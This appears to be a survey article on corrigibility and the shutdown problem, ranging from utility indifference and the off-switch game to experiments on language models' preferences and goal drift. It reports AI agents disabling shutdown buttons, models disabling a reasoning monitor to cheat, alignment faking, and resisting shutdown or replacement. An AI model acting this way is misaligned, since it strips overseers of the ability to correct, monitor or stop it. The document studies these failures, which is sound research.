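| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Every rewrite raises the test score and lowers the true score. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

Moser and colleagues prove that any automatic test that always reaches a verdict must either accept some rewrite that isn't an improvement or reject one that is. They construct a successor that runs the test on its own code, then does badly if accepted and well if rejected. Keeping the test secret makes such a successor harder to build, but the test would still misjudge some rewrites.

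A strict time limit blocks this trick, because the successor can't finish running the test before its time is up. The test then reliably checks what the successor does within the limit, which may not be what its designer cares about. The theorem covers only fully automatic tests, so it doesn't rule out tests that consult a person.

### When a better model lacks the old concepts

Even if an agent can check its successor perfectly, the successor may still learn something that makes the goal unclear. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents whose goals refer to things in their model of the world, or ontology. If such an agent replaces its model with a better one, the old goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that agents need a definite procedure for resolving it before they can plan.

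For example, an agent's first model might classify machines as healthy or faulty. In this model, a faulty machine overheats on 50% of days and makes bad parts on 50% of days, while a healthy one does neither. As before, leaving a machine faulty has a utility of −10 and repairing it has a utility of −3.

The agent then learns that there are no "faulty" machines as such, only machines with specific defects. One defect, a blocked vent, causes a machine to overheat on 50% of days but to produce bad parts on only 10%. The agent has to work out how bad it is to leave a blocked vent alone.

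| How the agent translates "faulty" | Utility of leaving the vent blocked | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| By how often the machine overheats | −10 | Repair |
| By how often it makes bad parts | −2 | Leave alone |
| By the average of the two | −6 | Repair |

All three translations assign the original utilities to a machine that fits the old description of faulty or healthy. They differ only on machines that the first model couldn't describe. The owner, who sells the parts, might prefer the second translation, and the worker who stands next to the machine might prefer the first. The old utility function doesn't determine which translation to use, because its designer never had to say whether overheating or bad parts made a fault worth repairing.

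A designer could avoid the crisis by defining utility in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, which keep their meaning when the model changes. But the agent might then tamper with those inputs, and Hibbard's remedy for tampering relies on the agent's model of the world, so the translation problem returns. For example, if the agent comes to describe the world in terms of particles, it will need some way to identify which particles make up his dogs.

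## Leaving an agent's goals open to correction

The owner of the machines could edit the agent's utility function to specify how bad a blocked vent is. But a realistic agent has a reason to prevent the edit even when its current function is wrong.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with correction by its programmers. It lets them alter it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage. When it rewrites itself or builds other agents, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

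Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for deception would be enough, because an agent that gains from misleading its programmers will look for ways to do so that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They would rather build an agent that has no incentive to mislead its programmers.

### The shutdown problem

They study a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have written a normal utility function, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down safely. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five requirements:

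1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It has an incentive to build helpers and successors only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises the normal utility function.

A fixed reward for shutting down tends to break the second requirement or the third. Suppose normal work adds 10 to the agent's score, the operator has a 50% chance of pressing the button, and disabling the button lowers the score by 1. If shutdown adds 4, the agent scores 7 on average by leaving the button alone and 9 by disabling it. If shutdown adds 16, the agent gains by getting the operator to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward close to 10 avoids both problems, but the right reward changes whenever the value the agent expects from normal work changes.

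### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's solution is to make the AI indifferent to the threat. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is:

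If nobody presses the button: normal utility

If someone presses it: shutdown utility + compensation

The compensation is the normal utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button, minus the shutdown utility it expects if someone does. Here it is 10 − 4 = 6. The agent now expects 10 whether or not the operator presses the button, but would expect only 9 if it disabled the button. After a press, the compensation no longer depends on what the agent does, so the agent picks the act with the highest shutdown utility, which is shutting down.

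By the same arithmetic, the agent has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery. Adding a stop command lowers utility by 0.01, and shutting down with machinery that can't stop has a utility of −1,000.

| Software | Normal utility | Shutdown utility | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop command | 9.99 | 4 | 5.99 | 9.99 |
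| Without one | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent leaves out the stop command to save 0.01. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however small the saving and however large the damage. It isn't obvious how much the agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. An agent that put this above everything else might use all its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

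Compensation can also give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. In another example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button after tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the compensation is based on a normal utility of 10, and building the arm is worth 10. Soares and colleagues compare this to the way evidential decision theory treats good news, and suggest that a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix it. They see no such remedy for the missing stop command.

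*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a related design that does give the agent an incentive to protect the part of its reward that governs shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a broad class of problems. In that class, the agent can permanently replace its rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any normal reward, an option that appeals to a hedonistic agent but not to a realistic one.

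### Making the agent unsure of the right goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off.

Suppose the act is worth +10 to the human with a probability of 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The human knows which.

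Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switch itself off: 0

Propose the act and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The human provides information, like the sensor on the faulty machine, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the value-of-information theorem. The robot should accept a loss of up to 4 to keep its off switch or repair a broken one, because the human's use of the switch reflects what the human knows. If lightning triggered the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options.

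People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when e reaches 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that thinks the act is more likely good than harmful should wait only if the human's error rate is below the probability it gives to the act being harmful. A robot that is 99% sure the act is good would therefore act without waiting for a human who errs 2% of the time. A robot that is certain the act is good gains nothing by waiting, and it expects to lose value if the human can err.

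Sometimes a robot is right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also consider people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to wait for the person's decision when the stakes are high. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human can make mistakes, a robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone may not be enough.

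In this design, the robot always aims to maximise the human's utility. Only its beliefs about that utility change, so it has no reason to protect its first guess. If each lesson instead overwrites the utility function itself, a realistic agent will want to rewrite itself into one that no longer learns, as *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* points out. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, an agent that does accept amendments to its goal has an incentive to manipulate people into making amendments that let it score higher.

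### When the agent is unsure about the wrong things

Uncertainty helps only if the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a game that has numerical payoffs. A safe act is worth 1, and a risky act is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus instead of a minus, which would make the agent think the risky act is worth either 2 or 54.

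An agent with this error takes the risky act whatever the human recommends, because that act is best under both of its hypotheses. The human loses 50 in 5% of games, an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in all the other games, where the best possible result is 2. An off switch makes no difference, because the agent values shutting down at 0 and going ahead at 2 or more.

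Carey then tries some repairs. In one, the programmers hard-code the agent to obey the switch. The human can then get 0.9 on average by recommending the safe act and shutting down any agent that ignores the advice. But this works only if the agent can't avoid the situation in which the switch operates, because a faulty agent that can avoid it will. Another repair gives the agent a large reward for shutting down, but then the working agents shut down as well, so the human gains nothing.

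Carey also tests a simple form of compensation, in which shutting down gives the agent the utility it would have expected from carrying on after reaching the switch. The agent then accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would leave it even slightly worse off, but avoids the switch if it can gain even a little by doing so, for example by using the switch's parts for something else.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem still holds, but Carey argues that it can't replace a working shutdown button. People want such a button for when other safeguards have failed, such as when the agent's prior or reward function is wrong. He would prefer shutdown to depend on one small module that engineers can verify.

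### Planning as if the goal will never change

An ignorant agent, which plans as if its present goal will always guide its actions, doesn't need the right prior over human goals. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gives figures for one of the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues designed. The direct route to the target is worth 42, but crosses a square with a 50% chance of freezing the agent. A detour to press a button that disables this interruption is worth 38. Even if the only penalty for freezing were the lost reward, the direct route would be worth only 21 on average, so an agent that takes interruptions into account presses the button. An ignorant agent compares 42 with 38 and takes the direct route.

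Leike and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour. The A2C agent learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which uses Q-learning, ignored the interruptions.

Everitt and colleagues add that ignorant agents can be simpler to build, because they don't have to predict how a new reward function would change their later behaviour. The approach partly resembles utility indifference, since before anyone presses the button, a compensated agent behaves exactly as if it believed that nobody would.

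The drawback is that the agent also overlooks harmful changes, as Rainbow did when it drank the whisky. An ignorant agent would also prepare badly for a correction it could easily foresee. If its owner had announced a shutdown for tonight, the agent might still start a two-day repair and leave a machine in pieces.

### Leaving shutdown times unranked

As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains, Thornley proved in 2024 that under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects after one. As a solution, he proposes an agent that has a preference between two courses of events only if it shuts down at the same time in both.

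Suppose the agent that maintains machines will shut down on either day 1 or day 10. Disabling the shutdown button makes day 10 more likely, but takes as long as one repair.

| Choice | Shutdown on day 1 | Shutdown on day 10 | Average repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% chance, 5 repairs | 50% chance, 50 repairs | 27.5 |
| Disable it | 10% chance, 4 repairs | 90% chance, 49 repairs | 44.5 |

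An ordinary agent disables the shutdown button because doing so raises the average number of repairs. Thornley's agent compares the number of repairs for each shutdown date separately. Disabling the button leads to one fewer repair on either date, so the agent leaves it alone. A gap in the agent's ranking of the two dates works better than indifference between them, because an indifferent agent would prefer whichever date was slightly improved. Gustafsson would object that such gaps are irrational.

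Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 by training agents to collect coins in gridworlds where pressing a button made the game longer. The reward shrank when an agent kept choosing the same length, which taught it to vary its choice. The researchers measured how evenly the agents chose between lengths and what share of the available coins they collected in the time they had. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

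In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much. If the short game offers one coin and the long one offers 1,000, a perfectly neutral agent still picks the short game half the time. It averages about 500 coins but scores perfectly on both measures. The problem could arise wherever an agent influences how long it runs. For example, a robot that had to recharge its battery might let the battery run out half the time. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) adds that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed.

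Thorstad also questions whether the theorem shows that a fix is necessary. One of its assumptions is that the agent cares about the consequences of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. An agent that respects people's wishes would care about the tampering, at least after someone had asked it to shut down. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an agent to be averse to tampering. Thorstad replies that an agent could fall well short of perfect alignment and still heed an urgent warning about a catastrophe. They disagree about how badly training is likely to go, which the theorem can't settle.

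### Rewriting the goal

Hudson proposes a way to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one:

1. Let the agent refuse, at no cost, any update that arrives through official channels.
2. For each ordinary act, estimate the total reward the original goal would receive if the agent took that act and refused updates.
3. Pay the agent this estimate as soon as it picks the act, whether or not it refuses updates, and give it no interest in later rewards.
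4. Add a fixed bonus, δ, if it picks the version of the act that accepts updates.

The new reward for an act is therefore the estimate from step 2, plus δ if the agent accepts updates. Here is the result for the gridworld with the 50% chance of interruption, if freezing is worth 0 and δ is 1.

| Act | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse updates | 42 | 42 |
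| Direct route, accept updates | 21 | 43 |
| Press the button first, refuse updates | 38 | 38 |
| Press the button first, accept updates | 38 | 39 |

Since the agent loses nothing by refusing an update, pressing the button wastes time under either goal. The bonus then makes the agent accept updates. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, even if none arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

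Hudson proves that the new goal leads to the same ordinary acts as the original, so it loses nothing before someone requests an update. No other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standard. The agent also lets people interrupt an act halfway through. It has no incentive to tamper with its rewards, because it receives each reward before the act takes effect.

The proof requires that the original goal place no value on which goal the agent has. The performance comparison also requires that the world respond to the agent's acts, not directly to its goal. A predictor that reads the agent's goal, as in some versions of Newcomb's problem, would violate this condition. Hudson expects direct responses to the goal to usually help, because people are more willing to cooperate with corrigible agents.

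An extension adds a penalty for creating agents that aren't corrigible. It assumes the designer has a list of the acts that create such agents, and Hudson leaves making that list to later work.

The new goal also keeps any side effects of the original one. If the agent could gain 0.1 by taking the update channel apart and reusing the pieces, the estimate for that act would be 0.1 higher, and the transformed agent would do it. Carey found the same weakness in compensation. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block updates by accident, and recommends ensuring that it loses at least a little value by disrupting the channel.

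Hudson trained agents in a gridworld with an official shutdown signal that arrived 90% of the time. In the two layouts where the signal was active, transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, while agents trained in four other ways accepted it in less than 10%. Agents trained in one of those four ways could not refuse shutdown, and they learned to press the button that disabled the signal in 63% and 80% of runs. This supports Carey's warning about hard-coded obedience. Transformed agents also accepted 95% to 98% of the time in a fruit-picking task where the update changed their goal. Agents given a large reward for accepting did nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, but accepted only 74% of the time when it was scarce.

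A test with three language models provides weaker evidence. Hudson gave them programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, told them to cheat, and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With a prompt meant to express the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. But that prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it, so the result mainly shows that they followed an explicit instruction. Training a language model on the transformed goal would be a better test.

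### What each design asks of the agent

The designs rely on different beliefs and preferences. They also differ in how much the agent would give up to repair a broken off switch, if its normal goal places no value on the switch itself.

| Design | Beliefs | Preferences | Most it would pay for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Accurate forecasts of its utility with and without a press | Values both cases equally | 0 |
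| Off-switch game | Unsure of the human's utility, with the truth among its hypotheses | Wants whatever the human wants | 4 in the example |
| Ignorant planning | Plans as if its goal will never change | Any ordinary goal | 0 |
| Unranked shutdown times | Ordinary beliefs | No ranking between different shutdown times | 0 |
| Corrigibility transformation | Accurate forecasts of what the original goal would achieve if the agent refused updates | Cares only about its immediate reward | 0 |

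Only the agent in the off-switch game has a reason of its own to maintain the switch, and it loses that reason if it becomes too confident or its prior leaves out the truth. With the other designs, the programmers could make a working switch part of the agent's normal goal, but they would then have to get at least that part right the first time.

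## Testing whether trained models decide and keep goals this way

Designs for correctable agents assume that engineers can specify what the agent believes and prefers. Developers instead train a language model to predict text, then adjust it with human feedback and other rewards until it answers the way they want. Any preferences the model has are by-products of that training, so researchers have to test how well decision theory describes them.

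### Choices that mostly fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A model's answer to the same question could vary, so the researchers assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average, μ, with variance σ²:

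P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle of the kind money pumps exploit. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the gambles' expected utilities, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average for the individual candidates.

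One result fits the standard theory less well. When choosing between $1,000 now and another sum later, larger models increasingly followed a hyperbolic discount curve, as people tend to. For example, if an agent values a payment in t months at its amount divided by 1 + t, it prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, which is worth only $750 to it. If both payments are delayed by a year, they are worth about $77 and $107, so the agent prefers the $1,500, but once the year has passed it will switch to the $1,000. An agent with a constant discount factor, like those in the theorems about self-modification, never reverses its preference this way. A hyperbolic agent that foresaw the reversal would have a reason to bind or rewrite its later self.

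Most of this evidence comes from forced choices between two descriptions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) looked at choices between real tasks and also found that coherence rises with capability, though it cites other researchers who found only moderate coherence in such choices.

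### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that the remaining inconsistencies are not just noise. They asked seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, to compare jokes, people in runaway-car dilemmas, populations of US cities and half-lives of isotopes. If a model has a single ranking and the same amount of noise for every item, its choices must meet a certain condition. For example, if it picks X over Y 60% of the time and Y over Z 84% of the time, it must pick X over Z at least 84% of the time. The models broke this condition more than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

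This doesn't by itself refute Mazeika and colleagues, whose formula allows utility to vary more for some outcomes than for others. Suppose X has an average utility of 2 and a variance of 15.5, while Y and Z have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of ½. The formula then predicts that a model will choose X over Y 60% of the time, Y over Z 84% of the time, and X over Z only 69% of the time, even though the average utilities give a single ranking of X, then Y, then Z.

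But a single ranking with independent noise of this kind cannot produce a cycle in which each option beats the next most of the time. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

They suggest that a model has several consistent rankings and draws one at random for each answer. This can produce cycles, as majority voting on a company board can. In their analysis, explaining DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to the car dilemmas took the equivalent of about 4.9 rankings, while explaining Gemma 4 31B's took one. OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations also took about 4.9. Since those questions have right answers, the extra rankings probably reflect patchy knowledge rather than competing values. The models were fairly small, and Mazeika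 and colleagues found that cycles become rarer as models grow.

Agents also use language models to estimate what a person wants. If a model estimates that an owner would pay 10 for one item and 7 for another, it should also estimate that she would be indifferent between the first item and the second plus a payment of 3. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested relations like this and found that no single utility function could reproduce the models' answers. A robot in the off-switch game that relied on such answers would have conflicting estimates of the human's utility.

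### Preferences that don't motivate better work

A model could have a consistent ranking that affects only its answers to questions about preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, the researchers told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the work without being told which prompt had produced it.

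| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well or not | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from 50%. An expected-utility maximiser might also do equally good work for both outcomes if it were indifferent to effort and preferred either outcome to losing. But then urging it to do well would make no difference. The other rows show that the models could produce better work and that the judges noticed the improvement.

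The experiment shows that a good fit to a utility function isn't enough to predict what a model will work for. It doesn't rule out that a model would respond to a prize it believed was real, or that its preferences affect which actions it takes instead of how well it writes.

### Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of test questions about Newcomb-like problems in December 2024. They found that models that were better at decision theory and more capable in general were more likely to favour taking one box, according to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*. Anthropic reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.7, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026).

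A model can know what CDT recommends and still disagree with it, so the tests measure knowledge and agreement separately. According to Epoch AI, the DTBench benchmark, which Oesterheld mostly wrote, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about the model's own attitudes. Most Newcomb-like problems do not distinguish EDT from functional decision theory.

The correlation with capability doesn't show that better reasoning leads to one-boxing. Newer models may also have read more text that defends it, or had different training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train Kimi, a Chinese model, in prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. Each copy got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. Kimi became more favourable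 to causal decision theory. One possible reason is that whenever the copies chose differently, the defector got the higher reward.

*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* also describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem and gave a credence of 1/3 in heads in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Six chose to smoke in the lesion problem, and the seventh declined to answer.

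A follow-up question replaced the million dollars with $1,001. With a perfect predictor, taking one box is still better by $1. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, agents who take one box average about $991 and those who take both average about $1,010, so EDT and functional decision theory recommend taking both. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Grok 4 calculated the same averages as DeepSeek but still chose one box, which suggests its answer didn't come from the calculation.

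The Sleeping Beauty answers are similarly hard to interpret, because a model can repeat 1/3 from the many published discussions of the problem. Offering models the bets in Briggs's Dutch book, which exploits thirders who follow EDT, would reveal more than asking for a credence. The answers were not very firm either, since a long discussion could sometimes persuade Claude to become a double halfer, with 55% confidence.

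### Cooperation with agents that seem similar

Kundu and colleagues tested how models respond to evidence that another agent resembles them. Nine models read a similarity score between 0% and 100%, then played a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In their version, as in the example from Meulemans and colleagues, an agent that treats the score as the chance that the other player would make the same change should cooperate when the score is above 50%.

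| Models | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and always cooperated from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both acts at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rose |

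When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The models' written reasoning mostly cited their own payoff, not the other player's welfare. At high similarity scores, it often included the argument that similar reasoners will choose alike. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as something it couldn't affect, which is how a CDT agent reasons.

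Some models responded to the score even when it meant nothing. In one test, Kundu and colleagues told them that it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when it was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the score as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, at a score of 100%. An agent following EDT would ignore such a score because it provides no evidence about the other player's choice. Anyone who can supply a false score could exploit a model that responds to meaningless scores.

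Models also overestimated their similarity when they judged it themselves. Their answers on a hard exam often differed, but they still rated one another as highly similar after reading one another's explanations. Mutual cooperation would have given each model a payoff of 2, and mutual defection a payoff of 1. Using their own ratings, the models averaged about 1.6 per game, compared with 1.02 when the similarity score measured how often their answers agreed. Overestimating their similarity helped them here, but it would also make them easier to exploit.

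Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models in the simplest case, where each model knows that the other player is running the same model. The games lasted one round and allowed no communication. A score of 0 matched the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, and 1 was the best joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and two other types.

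Several smaller models did well when both players had to choose the same action but scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different ones. Two copies that reason alike tend to pick the same action, which was also the absent-minded driver's problem. Choosing at random, as the equilibrium requires, would have scored 0.

The baseline was an equilibrium, not the same models playing against a stranger. Some of the gains may therefore come from models picking an obvious option that any player would pick, rather than from reasoning about a copy.

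### Losing an assigned goal

Agents also have to keep a goal while they work. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave four models the role of a fund manager with a goal such as minimising the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent then received news reports and emails containing arguments for pursuing profit instead, but no instruction to change its goal. The researchers measured drift by comparing the agent's investments with those it made without this pressure. If the proportion of its budget invested in shares that suited its goal fell from 80% without pressure to 60% with it, the drift was 0.2.

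All four models drifted from their goals. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 if it was to make profits. Telling the agent to ignore everything except the goal almost eliminated the drift.

In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit first as a means to their real goal, then switch back to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though it sometimes kept some that it already held. Agents were generally worse at undoing earlier choices than at making new ones.

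Nobody had changed these models' code or goals, so the drift was not self-modification. Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents were copying their earlier actions. They replaced the profit-seeking rounds with a message of equal length that repeated a single token, a short piece of text that models read. This caused much less drift, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the rounds but replaced the agent's own responses with meaningless text, the agents had more trouble as the number of rounds increased. Most of the correlations between this effect and the original drift were not statistically significant, so the evidence for copying is only suggestive.

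In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence. They ran the same simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed almost no drift in 30 rounds. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, they continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests.

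In another test, the researchers replaced the original goal with its opposite after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasons before it answers usually switched to the new one. At least in Qwen's case, copying is a more likely explanation than goal-content integrity, because the same model also abandoned its assigned goal when the earlier messages showed that goal being abandoned.

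Neither study shows whether models keep goals they acquired in training. Some apparent drift may even happen because models keep those goals. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. In Menon and colleagues' hospital simulation, models were assigned the goal of putting insured patients first and were pressured to treat the sickest first. A model that gives in may be failing to keep the assigned goal, or it may be acting on values it already had.

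### Acting to keep a goal

To protect its goals rather than just continue as before, a model has to recognise that a change is coming, expect the change to affect its later behaviour, and act to prevent it.

Mazeika and colleagues tested only whether models say they dislike changes to their preferences, by asking about futures in which one preference had reversed. Larger models tended to show more dislike for reversals of their strongest preferences. A realistic agent would give similar answers, but the researchers stress that this doesn't show present models resist changes.

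Models' behaviour also provides evidence. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values without being told to. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues extended the work to 25 models in 2025 and found similar behaviour in five, from Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google. They concluded that only Claude 3 Opus was mainly and consistently trying to keep its goals.

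*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews related tests in which models from several companies acted to avoid shutdown or replacement. These tests are weaker evidence of goal protection, because a model may resist shutdown only to finish its current task. The researchers also designed the situations to provoke such behaviour, so the results don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

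Chin thinks the behaviour results from pursuing a goal with enough knowledge of the situation and the means to act, which is close to Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument. Palisade Research, which ran some of the shutdown tests, suggests instead that training on mathematics and coding may reward models for getting around obstacles. If so, a model could resist a change without valuing its present goals.

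A third possibility is that models imitate what people have written about AI systems under threat. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced harmful behaviour in one test from 65% to 19%. This suggests that such text affects what models do, but it doesn't show that imitation caused the original behaviour, since the training could also have changed the model's preferences.

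The theory of self-modification suggests a way to test whether a model is protecting its goal or imitating stories about threatened machines. A realistic agent has no reason to resist a change that leaves its behaviour the same. Testers could therefore describe two updates in equally alarming terms, only one of which would change what the model does. A model protecting its goal should object mainly to that update, while an imitator would probably object to both. The comparison would be more informative with an unusual goal that AIs defend in few stories.

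To test for drift, researchers can change the earlier messages while keeping the goal fixed, as Menon and colleagues did. Researchers can also ask the model what its goal is. Arike and colleagues found that models that drifted more were more likely to state the wrong goal. But a model that was protecting a goal might hide it, so its answer would be less reliable.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Chin reports that in one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude misbehaved much more often when it reasoned as if the situation were real. If models rarely protect their goals in tests, they could therefore still do so more often in real use.
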